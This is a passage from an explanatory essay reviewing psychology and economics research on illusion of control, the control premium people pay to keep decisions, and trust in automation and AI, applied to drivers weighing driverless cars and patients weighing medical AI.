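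Feeling safer could also lead people to take more risks. In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed 96 drivers video of traffic filmed from the driver's position. They told half to imagine driving and half to imagine being passengers, then measured their preferred speed, how closely they would follow another car, which gaps they would accept and when they would overtake. Those who imagined driving wanted to go 9.97 km/h faster than the car in the video, compared with 6.32 km/h faster for those who imagined being passengers.

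The other three measures showed no significant difference. Four independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about 19 percent of the time, so the difference in speed could be one. Even if the difference is real, it isn't necessarily an illusion. A person who imagines that she can brake whenever she likes has some reason to accept a higher speed than a person who has to rely on someone else to brake.

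### Drivers can slow down

A driver who feels uneasy on a bend can slow down, while her passenger can only ask her to. The driver also knows when she has seen a cyclist ahead and is about to brake, but her passenger may not know until the car slows. So a driver may be partly right to feel less at risk than her passenger does.

*The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (Starkey and Charlton, 2020) compared how drivers and passengers rated risk on real roads. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route on rural roads near the University of Waikato in New Zealand, and ten rode it as passengers while a research assistant drove. Another 14 watched video of 13 places on the route. A tone sounded at each of these places, and the participants rated it from 1 (safe) to 10 (unsafe).

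Average ratings were lowest among the drivers, higher among the passengers, and highest among the video observers. Only the difference between drivers and observers was clearly significant. The difference between drivers and passengers, which is more relevant to handing over the wheel, had a p-value of 0.075, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in 13.

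Starkey and Charlton think the drivers probably adjusted their speed to keep their risk at a level they were happy with, but did not record how people drove at the 13 places. If the drivers did slow down, some of their lower risk ratings were accurate because their trips were safer.

The groups differed in other ways too. The drivers had held a licence for an average of 22.6 years and the passengers for 14.1, and confidence tends to rise with experience. The researchers asked the drivers how safe they felt, but asked the observers how risky the road seemed. The observers also saw only short clips and could not feel the road.

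The places where the groups disagreed are also hard to explain with a simple theory of control. All four were straight stretches with good visibility. On narrow, winding roads, where steering and braking make the most obvious difference, drivers felt about as much at risk as everyone else. Perhaps difficult driving reminds people of what could go wrong, and drivers feel most in control when the road is easy.

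Being in control did not noticeably help people judge the roads. Starkey and Charlton compared the ratings with engineering scores of how dangerous each place was. The correlation was 0.53 for observers, 0.37 for passengers and 0.28 for drivers. With only 13 places, none of these correlations was statistically significant, so their order may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the drivers' lower ratings came from a better understanding of the danger.

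### When people underestimate their control

Langer studied lotteries because people have no influence over the draw, but this is also a weakness. When actual influence is zero, people can only misjudge it by overestimating it, so someone who was merely unsure of her influence would seem to have an illusion of control.

In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) gave people tasks over which they had varying amounts of real control. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0 or 15 percent of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85 percent of the time, and were accurate when it always worked.

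Gino and colleagues attribute this to people's imperfect information about how much control they have. Their estimates are too high when their true control is low and too low when it is high. If someone hedges by moving her estimate halfway towards 50 percent, for example, she will say 32.5 percent when her true control is 15 percent and 67.5 percent when it is 85 percent. This explanation doesn't assume that people want to feel powerful.

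Gino has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies, so it matters who handled the data in this one. On Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, a web page for statements by the paper's authors, Moore wrote in 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had since repeated the second of the three studies and largely reproduced its results.

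People therefore don't always overrate their control. On this account, a driver stopped at a red light will probably overestimate what little influence she has over the car behind. She has nearly complete control over whether she drives drunk or reads her phone, but may underestimate how much safer she would be if she never did either. Drivers who dismiss their own crash as a freak event are also underestimating their control, although some may just be making excuses.

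A driver who underestimates her control in this way can still underestimate her crash rate. She may think that crashes are mostly bad luck and that she will stay lucky.

The mouse task results also make the difference between drivers and passengers harder to explain. If people underestimate control when they have a lot of it and overestimate it when they have little, they should underestimate how much control they gain by moving from the passenger seat to the driver's seat. Yet people seem to think the move makes them safer, when on average it can't. They may be right about how much control a driver has but forget that someone else has that control when they are passengers. A driver can also see a bend and slow down.

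A driverless car can slow down too. If people underestimate this ability, they will overestimate the car's crash rate, even if they are right about their own. The driver from the earlier examples has 4 crashes per million miles and could use a machine that has 3. If she knows her own rate but feels that any risk is 50% higher when she isn't driving, she will treat the machine's rate as 4.5 and refuse it. Surveys that report only the difference in perceived risk between the two seats would give the same result for her as for a driver who thinks her own rate is 2.

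### From flying to driving after September 2001

Klein and Kunda argued in 1994 that people prefer risks they can control because they overestimate their own abilities. If so, people should sometimes choose the more dangerous of two options because it leaves them in charge. Driving instead of flying looks like an example, and many Americans seem to have made that choice after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

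In the last three months of 2001, after the September 11 attacks, domestic air-passenger miles fell by about 16 percent compared with the year before, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Our skewed perceptions of risk*. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) that some people drove instead of flying and died as a result. *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills* gives his estimate as 350 more road deaths than the average for the same months in the previous five years. That is more than the number of people who died on the four hijacked aircraft, which Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* puts at 266. Gigerenzer later extended the count to the twelve months after the attacks and got about 1,500 deaths.

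These estimates depend on how many people would have died anyway. Roughly 10,000 people die on American roads in a typical three months, so 350 extra deaths is a rise of about 3.5 percent, and a slightly different baseline would change the estimate a good deal. Su and colleagues objected that there had been no unusual increase in driving. The distance Americans drove rose by 2.9 percent in those three months, but it had been growing by about that much every year since 1970. If Su and colleagues are right, any extra deaths must have another cause, such as frightened people driving badly.

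*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to Gigerenzer, raises a different problem, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. National totals can show that people flew less and that more people died on the roads, but not that those who died would otherwise have flown.

In *9/11, Act II*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) partly answered both objections by looking at regions separately. Deaths rose much more in some regions than in others, and the best explanation for this variation was how much driving had increased in each region. This makes it more likely that extra driving caused at least some of the deaths, although regional totals can't show what caused any individual death.

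Even if all the deaths are real, they are weak evidence about control. Airline passengers had no more control over the plane on September 10 than they had a month later, so lack of control can't explain on its own why they stopped flying. Gigerenzer's explanation is that people avoid dread risks, which are unlikely events with very grave consequences, such as the deaths of many people at once. Lack of control may still have contributed, since Doğan lists a perceived lack of control and the potential for catastrophe among the features of dread risks. A passenger who already disliked having no control might have given up flying more readily once she was afraid.

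*Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* compared train travel, road traffic and fatal road accidents in Spain in the months after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in March 2004. Spaniards avoided the trains, but there was no corresponding rise in road deaths. Train passengers have no more control than airline passengers, so if lack of control were enough to make frightened people drive instead, road deaths should have risen in Spain too.

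## What people give up to keep a decision for themselves

Researchers separate a liking for control from overconfidence by asking a person how likely she thinks she and the other party each are to succeed. They then work out which choice would earn her the most if those beliefs were right. Whatever she gives up by choosing differently is her control premium. Because the calculation uses her own beliefs, overconfidence alone can't produce a premium.

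Owens and colleagues did this in the quiz experiment mentioned earlier. In its three main versions, 86 people previewed 20 logic questions for 15 seconds each, ten from their own quiz and ten from an anonymous partner's. After each preview, they estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer correctly, and the payment rule rewarded accurate estimates. They then made ten choices between staking $20 on one of their own answers and staking it on one of their partner's. The screen showed only the two probabilities they had stated. If a participant gave herself a 50 percent chance and her partner 55 percent, the bets were worth $10 and $11 to her, so betting on herself cost $1.

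The computer picked the questions at random, so people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. Given their actual beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves 56.3 percent of the time, but they did so 59.9 percent of the time. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over half, and Owens and colleagues attribute the rest to the control premium. The premium mattered mostly in close bets. When the two probabilities were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8 percent.

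The average premium was $0.62 to $1.19, or 8 to 15 percent of what participants could expect to earn from the bets, depending on the estimation method. By the more cautious method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a fixed premium had a premium of zero, and six had a negative one. The other 18 would have given up an average of $3.02.

Seeing the probabilities may have discouraged people from paying for control. Another 22 participants, who chose between the questions without stating any probabilities, bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time. Owens and colleagues give this higher figure in the abstract of the published version (2014), compared with a prediction of 56.4 percent.

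People may also overstate their beliefs on purpose. Under a common payment rule, stating a higher chance of success makes a participant more likely to be paid for her own performance instead of by lottery, so someone who likes betting on herself has a reason to exaggerate. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that people overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18 percent for this reason, and that at least 68 percent of what would usually be counted as overconfidence was deliberate. The earlier experiment by Benoît and colleagues used a similar rule, and its students gave themselves a 67 percent chance of finishing in the top half. If they exaggerated by 18 percent, their real average belief was about 57 percent, which is still too high but much closer to the truth.

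### Turning down a better adviser

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, tested whether people would pay for control both when trying to win money and when trying to avoid losing it. Their 50 participants first chose between two coloured shapes 120 times, looking for a rule that made some shapes better than others. There was no rule, and everyone was right exactly half the time. In gain rounds a right choice won £10, and in loss rounds a wrong choice lost £10.

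Participants then saw 120 new pairs. For each, they could choose for themselves or hand the choice to a computer algorithm, whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. They didn't find out whether these choices were right. At the end, they estimated their own success rate at 57 percent on average.

Suppose that in a gain round the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time and charges nothing. Delegating is worth

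0.80 × £10 = £8

A participant whose own choice is worth £5 gives up £3 if she turns down an algorithm worth £8. If she is as confident as the average participant, she thinks her choice is worth about £5.70 and that she is giving up only about £2.30. Someone with average preferences would still keep the choice, because participants on average became indifferent between choosing for themselves and using the algorithm only when the algorithm was worth £8.15.

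The average premium in gain rounds was £3.15, or £2.50 after allowing for what participants believed about themselves. In loss rounds it was £4.18, or £3.53 after the same adjustment. These figures are the most that people would have given up to keep a choice. Their actual losses averaged about 70p per choice. The paper describes the fee as payable only when the algorithm was right, but its worked example deducts the fee in full. If the main calculations did the same, they slightly understate the premium.

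The loss rounds are more relevant to safety because a safer machine is meant to prevent harm. People delegated about equally rarely in both kinds of round, though they might have been expected to prefer handing over a choice they could regret. They kept 47 to 48 percent of the choices they should have delegated and delegated only 5 percent of those they should have kept.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think participants knew they were losing money, because on average participants correctly estimated how often they had made the right decision about delegating. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Participants made the right decision about 74 percent of the time, but they could have known this without realizing that nearly all their mistakes came from keeping choices they should have delegated.

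The premium may also partly reflect distrust of the success rates shown on the screen. The researchers asked participants how good they thought they were, but not whether they believed those rates. Participants may also have kept decisions to avoid boredom, because choosing shapes was the only thing to do, and those who delegated had to watch a message saying that the adviser was choosing.

### Measuring the premium without asking about beliefs

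Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, avoided the problem of beliefs in a different way. One participant, the principal, started with the right to run a project and could hand that right to another, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and decided how much effort to pay for. An effort of 60 gave the project a 60 percent chance of success.

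The principal named the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over the project, without knowing what effort he had chosen. He took over if his effort was at least that high. She therefore only had to decide how much effort would be good enough, and didn't have to guess his choice.

In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, and failure paid her 100. If she kept the project and bought an effort of 60, which cost 36 points, she could expect

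(0.6 × 220) + (0.4 × 100) − 36 = 136 points

If the agent ran his preferred version with an effort of 40, he would pay for the effort and she could expect

(0.4 × 190) + (0.6 × 100) = 136 points

A principal who cared only about her expected earnings would accept any agent whose effort was at least 40. If she insisted on at least 50, she would be asking for at least 145 points, which means she would require an extra 9 points, or about 7 percent, to give up control.

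Real principals asked for 7.1 percent more on average. But a cautious person might reasonably prefer one of two gambles with the same average payoff, so Bartling and colleagues later showed the principals the same gambles without mentioning the project. They asked for the smallest guaranteed payment the principals would accept in place of each gamble. If control had no value of its own, principals would have valued the two gambles in each pair equally. They valued the ones that came from delegating 16.7 percent more, which means they had required extra compensation for giving up control. This premium was positive on average for 83 percent of the 69 principals.

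The premium roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the stakes. It was smallest when the principal's and agent's interests differed most, so principals were not just protecting themselves against an agent who wanted something else.

In a simpler test, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, found two gambles that a participant liked equally, then measured what she would pay to choose between them herself instead of leaving the choice to another participant. Because she liked them equally, she had nothing to gain by choosing. The 1,422 participants were willing to pay an average of 5 percent of the gamble's expected value to choose. That average includes both the 54 percent who would pay to choose and the 27 percent who would pay to have someone else do it.

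### When the other party is a machine

The shapes experiment shows that people will pay to keep a choice from an algorithm, but not whether they would pay more or less to keep it from a person. Freundt and colleagues also ran their experiment with a coin toss in place of the other participant. The average amount people would pay fell by half but remained above zero, so part of the premium seems to come from a dislike of having another person decide. But a coin has no skill, and people may feel differently about a machine that is good at the task.

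In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate to an AI agent or a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that what looks like algorithm aversion may be mostly a general wish to decide for oneself. Overconfidence could produce the same pattern, since someone who overrates her own forecasts has a reason to reject both agents. A special distrust of machines, however, would not easily explain the results.

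How much people care about control also depends on the decision. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 participants weighed control against better outcomes differently for decisions about money than for decisions about romance. People may also object less to delegating a decision if they can take it back. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found that 45 to 86 percent of participants let an algorithm set prices, and that significantly more did so when they could override it.

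### Which tasks people want to keep from AI agents

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July about AI agents, programs that can carry out a task for their user. There were 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The table shows answers for five of the areas, scored from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

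| Area | Average score | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | not given | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | not given | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

"Travel" here means tasks such as booking flights and planning a commute, not driving. The tasks closest to safety-critical decisions were checking symptoms, managing medication and watching for hazards at home.

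People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more to it. After adjusting for the other answers, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 more points of delegation, and each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.08 fewer. In the rule for delegating, trust is closer to M, the belief about the machine, and worry about losing fulfilment is closer to K, the control premium. The survey therefore suggests that beliefs about the machine matter more than the control premium, although trusting an AI with a task and wanting it to do the task may be nearly the same attitude.

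Wheeler and colleagues also gave people who wanted little or no AI involvement a list of possible reasons, including that a mistake would be too serious, that the task was too personal and that they enjoyed doing it. The paper doesn't report how many people chose each reason, which would have been the most direct evidence of why people refuse.

People who wanted some AI involvement described how it should work. One wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override, although Wheeler and colleagues describe a general preference for arrangements like this. Far more (66.2 percent) asked for help or collaboration, and 48.0 percent asked the AI to do the task itself. Some asked for both.

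The survey can't measure anyone's control premium because participants didn't have to give anything up. They were also unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it before, and 62 percent had a positive view of it.

### What the premium might mean in a car

The implications of the money experiments for driving depend heavily on whether the premium is a share of what is at stake or a fixed sum for each decision. If a driver knows she has 4 crashes per million miles, a premium of 15 percent, near the top of the range in the quiz experiment, would be 0.6 crashes per million miles. She would refuse a machine that had 3.5 but accept one that had 3, and a premium of this size could not make her refuse a machine ten times safer than she is.

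But the average premium in the same experiment was between $0.62 and $1.19 per decision. On a 10-mile trip, the driver has a 1 in 25,000 chance of crashing, or 40 in a million. A machine ten times safer would lower that to 4 in a million. If a crash would cost her the equivalent of $20,000, the reduction is worth 72 cents to her, so a premium of a dollar a trip would be enough to make her refuse the machine.

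The premium doubled with the stakes, which supports the percentage version. But even at the higher stakes, success paid the principal only about 20 to 35 Swiss francs. Driving also gives people pleasures that choosing a shape does not, though a driver stuck in traffic might pay not to drive. To find out what control is worth in a car, researchers would need to offer people real trips at different prices and measure how safe they thought each option was.

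### Whether paying for control is a mistake

A driver who enjoys driving and has accurate beliefs about the risks may not be making a mistake when she gives up some safety to keep control, because she gets enjoyment in return. But people may also value control out of habit, even where it does nothing for them, and then giving up safety for it is arguably a mistake.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the habit could arise because people often know best what suits them, so choosing for themselves usually turns out well, and because they learn more from results they brought about themselves. Neither advantage existed in the second part of the shapes experiment, where everyone had the same goal of earning money and nobody saw the results. Participants who kept their choices may have been following a rule that works elsewhere, although they may also have enjoyed choosing.

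One way to tell a mistake from a preference is to show people the cost and see whether they change their minds. In the quiz experiment, people bet on themselves less often when they could see the probabilities, which suggests that some hadn't fully considered the cost, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). But many still paid for control when they could see the probabilities, so it would be hard to argue that they had misunderstood their own interests.

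Even a considered preference for control is a weaker justification when other people share the risk. Suppose the driver has 4 crashes per million miles, the machine has 3, and her control premium is 0.6 crashes per million miles. If half the harm from her crashes falls on other people and she counts only her own half, she values the machine's improvement at 0.5. That is less than her premium, so she drives. If she counted all the harm, the improvement would be worth 1 and she would delegate. She has judged her own driving and the machine's correctly, but other people bear part of the extra risk she accepts for her enjoyment. Charging her for the harm to others, for example through insurance, would give her a reason to delegate without forbidding her to drive.

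Her enjoyment still matters. Most societies let people drive for pleasure even though it puts others at some risk. Whether the extra risk is acceptable depends on its size, and as machines get better at driving, a person who insists on driving imposes more avoidable risk on everyone else.

A doctor who likes to make her own diagnoses has a much weaker claim to keep making them, because almost all the risk falls on the patient. If a machine would do better, her enjoyment of the work can't justify the extra risk to the patient. A patient who wants a human doctor and understands the risk is mostly giving up his own safety, so his preference deserves more weight than hers.

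People may also want less control when others bear the consequences. In the model in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, delegating can have both a drawback, because the person gives up control, and a benefit, because it relieves her of responsibility for the outcome. A doctor who fears being responsible for a death might therefore have a negative control premium and delegate too readily. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who thought a task affected the well-being of those they cared about did not want significantly more or less AI involvement, after adjusting for their other answers. The survey did not ask about effects on strangers, whom a driver is most likely to put at risk outside her own car.

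## How self-confidence and distrust affect reliance on machines

A driver who refuses to hand control to a safer car may overestimate her own ability, underestimate the car's, or both. Psychologists began measuring these two beliefs together in the early 1990s by asking people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four of these experiments. Lee and his supervisor, Moray, published the best-known result in 1994.

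The plant had two pumps and a heater, and operators could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They rated how much they trusted the automatic controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. In an early version described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants ran the plant for 50 trials over three days, and a pump stopped responding accurately on trials 26 and 40. Each fault affected trust for several trials.

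Lee and Moray then compared the ratings with what operators did. Operators tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted themselves. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, write the relation as

preference for automatic control = trust − self-confidence

So an operator who has little trust in the automation may still use it if she has even less confidence in herself.

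A statistical model based on the two ratings explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The ratings alone would have explained less, because the model also included each operator's previous use of the automation and personal bias for or against it. People who used an automatic pump in one trial would probably use it in the next anyway. In a later experiment with different faults, Lee got similar results and found that operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation. In the rule for delegating, a bias towards manual control would act like a control premium.

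Gao and Lee also modelled how the preference changes over time. In their model, trust moves only part of the way towards the latest evidence. If B is how capable the automation now seems and s is the speed of adjustment, then, leaving out random variation,

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × B

Self-confidence follows the same kind of equation, and operators switch only when the difference between the two passes a threshold. With s at 0.5 and a threshold of about 0.27, the model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in data from 24 people. (Gao and Lee chose some of the settings because they fitted these data, so the model would probably do worse on new data.)

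Suppose an operator's trust is 0.9 and her self-confidence stays at 0.6. The automation fails completely, so B drops to 0. Her trust falls to 0.45 and then to 0.225, which is far enough below her self-confidence for her to take over. Once an engineer repairs the fault, B returns to 0.9, but the operator needs five steps to switch back, compared with two to take over. Her trust responds equally fast to good and bad performance, but the return takes longer because, even when the automation works well, her trust is only slightly above the level at which she switches back. Real operators may take longer still, since *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that failures usually affect trust more than successes do.

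The example assumes that the operator can see the automation working while she runs the plant by hand. People can judge how good some machines are only by using them. In the model, an operator who has stopped using such a machine gradually returns to her initial belief about it. A driver who has never been in a driverless car is in a similar position, except that she may hear about its mistakes from other people.

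Findings from simulated plants don't always replicate. FORRT's catalogue entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* records a failed replication in 2021 of a related experiment that Muir and Moray published in 1996. That failure concerned how trust develops, not whether people weigh trust against their self-confidence.

### Abandoning a machine that makes fewer mistakes

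An operator who takes over from a faulty pump acts sensibly. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people also stop using a machine that makes mistakes but still outperforms them.

In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well past students had done relative to their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, some saw how accurate their own predictions were, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

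People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, but seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose themselves. The same pattern appeared in all four experiments that varied what people saw, including one in which 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and made errors about twice as large as the model's. It also held among people who had seen the model outperform the human it was compared with, although in one experiment the difference for this group could have been due to chance.

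Overconfidence doesn't explain the reluctance to rely on the model very well. In the large airline experiment, people who had seen their own results and the model's estimated that the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average and that they were off by 8.3. Their estimate of their own error was almost exactly right. They overestimated the model's error, which averaged about 4.3, but on average they still thought the model was better than they were. Yet across the five experiments, most people who had seen the model's results chose the human forecasts, and so did most people who were equally confident in both.

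A control premium could explain some of these choices, but not all. In one experiment the human forecaster was another participant, so nobody could gain control by rejecting the model. People still chose the model less often after seeing it make mistakes. Their ratings may also not have captured how much they disliked a model they had seen make mistakes.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. The model ranked only six of the 50 states perfectly, but people who had seen no results expected it to get 30 right. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was more accurate, yet they made worse choices.

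Self-confidence did matter in another of the experiments. All 206 participants saw both sets of results, but the researchers paid some of them for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. These people were more confident in their own forecasts (3.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for everyone else) but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people rate themselves more favourably against others on easy tasks. Most driving is also easy, so drivers may be especially reluctant to hand it over to a machine.

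Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to reduce people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In three experiments with paid forecasts, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. Someone who can move a forecast by only a few points can't improve it much, so people seem to value a little control more than its effect on accuracy justifies. The adjustments often made the forecasts worse, but the adjusted forecasts can still be more accurate than those people would have made if they had ignored the algorithm altogether.

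### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and then all received the same advice of 163 pounds before giving a final answer. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45 percent of the way toward it, which is like changing a guess of 143 pounds to 152. People who thought it came from other participants moved 30 percent of the way. The other experiments gave similar results.

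| Task | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Weight on the same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whom someone would find attractive | 38% | 26% |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, they expected people to put more weight on the human advice.

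People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it outright, but they moved their own estimates only 34 percent of the way toward it.

The two sets of experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results also preferred it or were indifferent. People turned against the model because they saw it make mistakes.

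People are also less likely to choose an algorithm over themselves than over another person. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from Dietvorst's experiments without showing them any results. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Participants rated their confidence at about 3.8 out of 5 in the algorithm, 2.9 in themselves and 2.5 in another participant.

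Logg and colleagues suggest that some apparent algorithm aversion is really people overvaluing their own opinions. The ratings support this, since people had no good reason to expect to beat a randomly chosen stranger by that much at a task they had never tried. But a control premium would also make people choose themselves more often than a stranger. Separating the two explanations would require a design like that of Owens and colleagues' quiz experiment.

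Experience made people less receptive to advice in a study by Logg and colleagues. They asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make forecasts, some of them about world politics. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

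A driver considering a driverless car has most of these reasons to resist it. The car would replace her own judgement, she has years of practice, and she has probably seen reports of driverless cars making mistakes, while her own mistakes have rarely led to a crash. She should therefore be more reluctant than Logg's participants were, but it is hard to say how much more, because these experiments put only small sums of money at risk.

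### Patients who doubt medical AI

Patients can refuse a machine without overrating their own abilities, since few think they could diagnose themselves. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, even when the two performed equally well. They attributed this to a worry that the AI would overlook what was unusual about each patient. This worry no longer deterred people when the AI offered personalised care, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only advised a human doctor who made the decision.

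In an earlier experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006), people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and colleagues object that this is hard to call a mistake without knowing which was more accurate. A patient may reasonably assume that a doctor knows more than an unfamiliar program. The objection applies less to Longoni's experiments, which included cases where people knew how well each provider performed.

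A patient's worry that her case is unusual is a form of distrust. In the rule, it raises M, the error rate she expects from the machine in her own case, even if she accepts the published average. She may be right if the developers tested the machine mainly on people unlike her. A driver could have the same doubt about a self-driving car whose safety record comes from cities with better weather than hers.

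A meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, found that people tend to prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer a human. This pattern fits both the medical experiments and Logg's. On this account, people have no fixed attitude to algorithms, and their preferences should shift as AI becomes more capable. All 163 studies predate the AI systems of 2026, so the average preference they measured may already be out of date.

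### Delegating to AI over and over

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested the two beliefs again with an AI assistant. Their 240 American participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, before seeing the correct answer. They then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right and rated their confidence in themselves.

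Taken alone, self-confidence had a coefficient of −1.08. This is the change in the log-odds of delegating when confidence rises from 0 to 100 percent. A person who delegated half the time when she had no confidence in herself would delegate about 25 percent of the time when she had complete confidence. When Biswas and colleagues included both beliefs, measured from 0 to 1, they found

log-odds of delegating = constant + (1.92 × belief in the AI) − (1.54 × self-confidence)

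For someone who would otherwise delegate half the time, raising her belief in the AI by 20 percentage points would increase her chance of delegating to 59 percent, while raising her self-confidence by the same amount would reduce it to 42 percent. These estimates are adjusted for the task and the round.

This is close to the relation that Lee and Moray found more than 30 years earlier. If people delegated strictly according to the difference between the two beliefs, both coefficients would be the same size. They differ by 0.38, and each has a standard error of more than 0.3, so they could well be the same size. The gap is too small to establish Biswas and colleagues' claim that belief in the AI is the main influence and self-confidence a weaker one.

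Self-confidence may not have caused the choices. The researchers measured it rather than varying it at random, so confident people may have differed in other ways. Before the first round of each task, when participants had no results to go on, confidence did not significantly predict delegation. The estimate was −0.23 with a standard error of 0.62, which is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as −1.08.

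Biswas and colleagues found that participants changed their minds about the AI slowly. On average, people moved about half as far as Bayes' rule would require, given how firmly they had held their initial beliefs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people abandon an algorithm after a few mistakes, because the average covers both correct and incorrect answers, and people may still have reacted more strongly to the incorrect ones.

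Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who ended a task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Some of that link must exist because some people are more optimistic about AI in general, since it nearly vanished when the researchers looked only at changes within the same person. A better estimate comes from the random order of the tasks. The AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar and 90 percent on pictures, and the results imply that someone who had just finished the picture task would start the next task about 5 points more optimistic than someone who had just finished the grammar task.

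Biswas and colleagues wrote the AI's answers in this experiment in advance to keep its accuracy fixed, and they did not intend the accuracy levels to match those of real systems. The results therefore show how people act on their beliefs about an AI, but not what they believe about the AI systems they now use.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They could request advice that was real AI output, though from a GPT-4 model of early 2024. People requested advice more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. In a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who would receive advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

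So self-confidence can lead people to avoid machines, but using a machine can also make people more self-confident. That confidence may be unfounded. Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from each of the AI's plans, and people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

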